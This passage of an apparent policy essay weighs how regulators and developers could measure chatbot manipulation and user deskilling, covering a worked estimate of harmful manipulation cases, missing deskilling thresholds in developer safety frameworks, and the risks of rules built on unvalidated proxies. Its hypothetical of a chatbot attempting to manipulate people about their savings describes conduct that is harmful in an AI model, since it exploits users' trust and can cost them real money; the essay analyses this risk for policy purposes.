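The law does cover harm that is merely likely, so a regulator needn't wait for victims. It could estimate the number of serious cases like this:

serious cases = conversations × share with a manipulative attempt × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that cause significant harm

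Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot about their savings, and it tries to manipulate them in 1%. If 2% of those attempts succeed, and 5% of the successes cause significant harm, there will be 100 such cases. If only 0.1% of attempts succeed, there will be five.

Developers can use tests and usage records to estimate how often a model attempts manipulation. Data on fraud or bad investments might help them estimate how often a poor decision does serious damage. The success rate of manipulation attempts is harder to estimate, because experiments measure it with only a pound or two at stake.

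Researchers could vary the stakes within an ethical range, such as 50p to £20, and test whether the chatbot's effect shrinks as the stakes rise. A steep drop in the effect would be reassuring, but researchers would still be extrapolating from £20 to decisions about someone's pension. Complaints and court cases involve real losses, but they arrive late and cover only people who realised what had happened.

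### No threshold for the loss of skills

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic list no threshold for loss of skills in these policies. The document OpenAI wrote for the EU code has no such category either. A developer could therefore find that its assistant badly weakened people's unassisted work and still release it without breaking its own framework. Anthropic, for example, published a coding trial with evidence about learning that corresponds to none of its listed thresholds.

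The frameworks omit deskilling partly because they deal with severe harm, and OpenAI's criteria prioritise harm that is sudden or permanent. Deskilling is usually gradual, and people may recover with practice. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If 1,000 doctors each missed one extra fatal cancer a year because they had lost skill, the toll would be far higher than 50 deaths, but there would be no single incident.

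For now, this leaves most decisions about skills to the people who buy and use AI. A hospital can require doctors to do some procedures without AI, and a school can set exams on paper. Hospitals and schools are well placed to test people's skills without AI because they know which skills matter. But a small school can't run a large trial or change how a chatbot answers, so it depends on the developer for evidence and a better product.

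A developer could add a weaker commitment without claiming to know how much skill loss is catastrophic. For example, it might agree to run a randomised trial before selling a tutoring product to schools, and to publish the result whatever it was. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk, but such a commitment would fit better under ordinary product safety than under severe risk.

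### Acting before the measures are validated

The Center for Humane Technology argues for acting early. It says people warned about the risks of social media over a decade ago, but by the time the evidence was strong enough to act on, the platforms were enormous and the harms entrenched. AI is spreading faster, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. The Center also expects future assistants to be more persistent and more personal. It wants independent, published scores for qualities such as support for critical thinking, because companies already compete on capability benchmarks.

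The argument about speed is strong, but it depends on early measures at least roughly tracking the actual harms, and the Center itself describes the existing tools as unvalidated. If companies compete on these scores, as the Center hopes, they will also have more reason to train their models to score well on the proxy.

A rule based on a poor proxy could also block something useful. If Turkey had banned chatbots from maths lessons because of the ordinary chatbot's results, it would also have banned the tutor that gave hints, which had no detectable effect on exam scores. A cap on how far a chatbot may change people's beliefs could stop it from talking somebody out of a conspiracy theory. The Center accepts that AI can support learning and reduce symptoms of depression, so delay and restriction both harm some people.

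Neither side has set a numerical standard of proof. The Center wants evidence that is independent, replicated by other researchers, and understandable to non-experts, but it doesn't insist on decades of follow-up before companies face pressure to change. OpenAI's five criteria are the clearest published standard on the more cautious side, but they determine which risks the company tracks, not when a regulator should intervene. Someone who mainly fears a bad rule would reasonably ask for trials showing that products with better scores also leave people better off.

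For some risks other than manipulation, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. It also uses proxies cautiously, mainly to rule out dangerous capabilities. The case for such caution is weaker for manipulation than for biological attacks, which could kill many people at once, but OpenAI's decisions show that developers can act on incomplete evidence when they consider the stakes high enough.

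The amount of evidence needed to justify a rule should also depend on what the rule would do. Requiring developers to publish their test results, or to give independent researchers access to usage records, does relatively little harm if the proxy turns out to be wrong, and would help researchers find out whether it is. Banning a product or certifying it as safe requires much better evidence. Certification may be riskier than a ban, because a school that trusts the certificate may stop testing what its pupils can do without AI.
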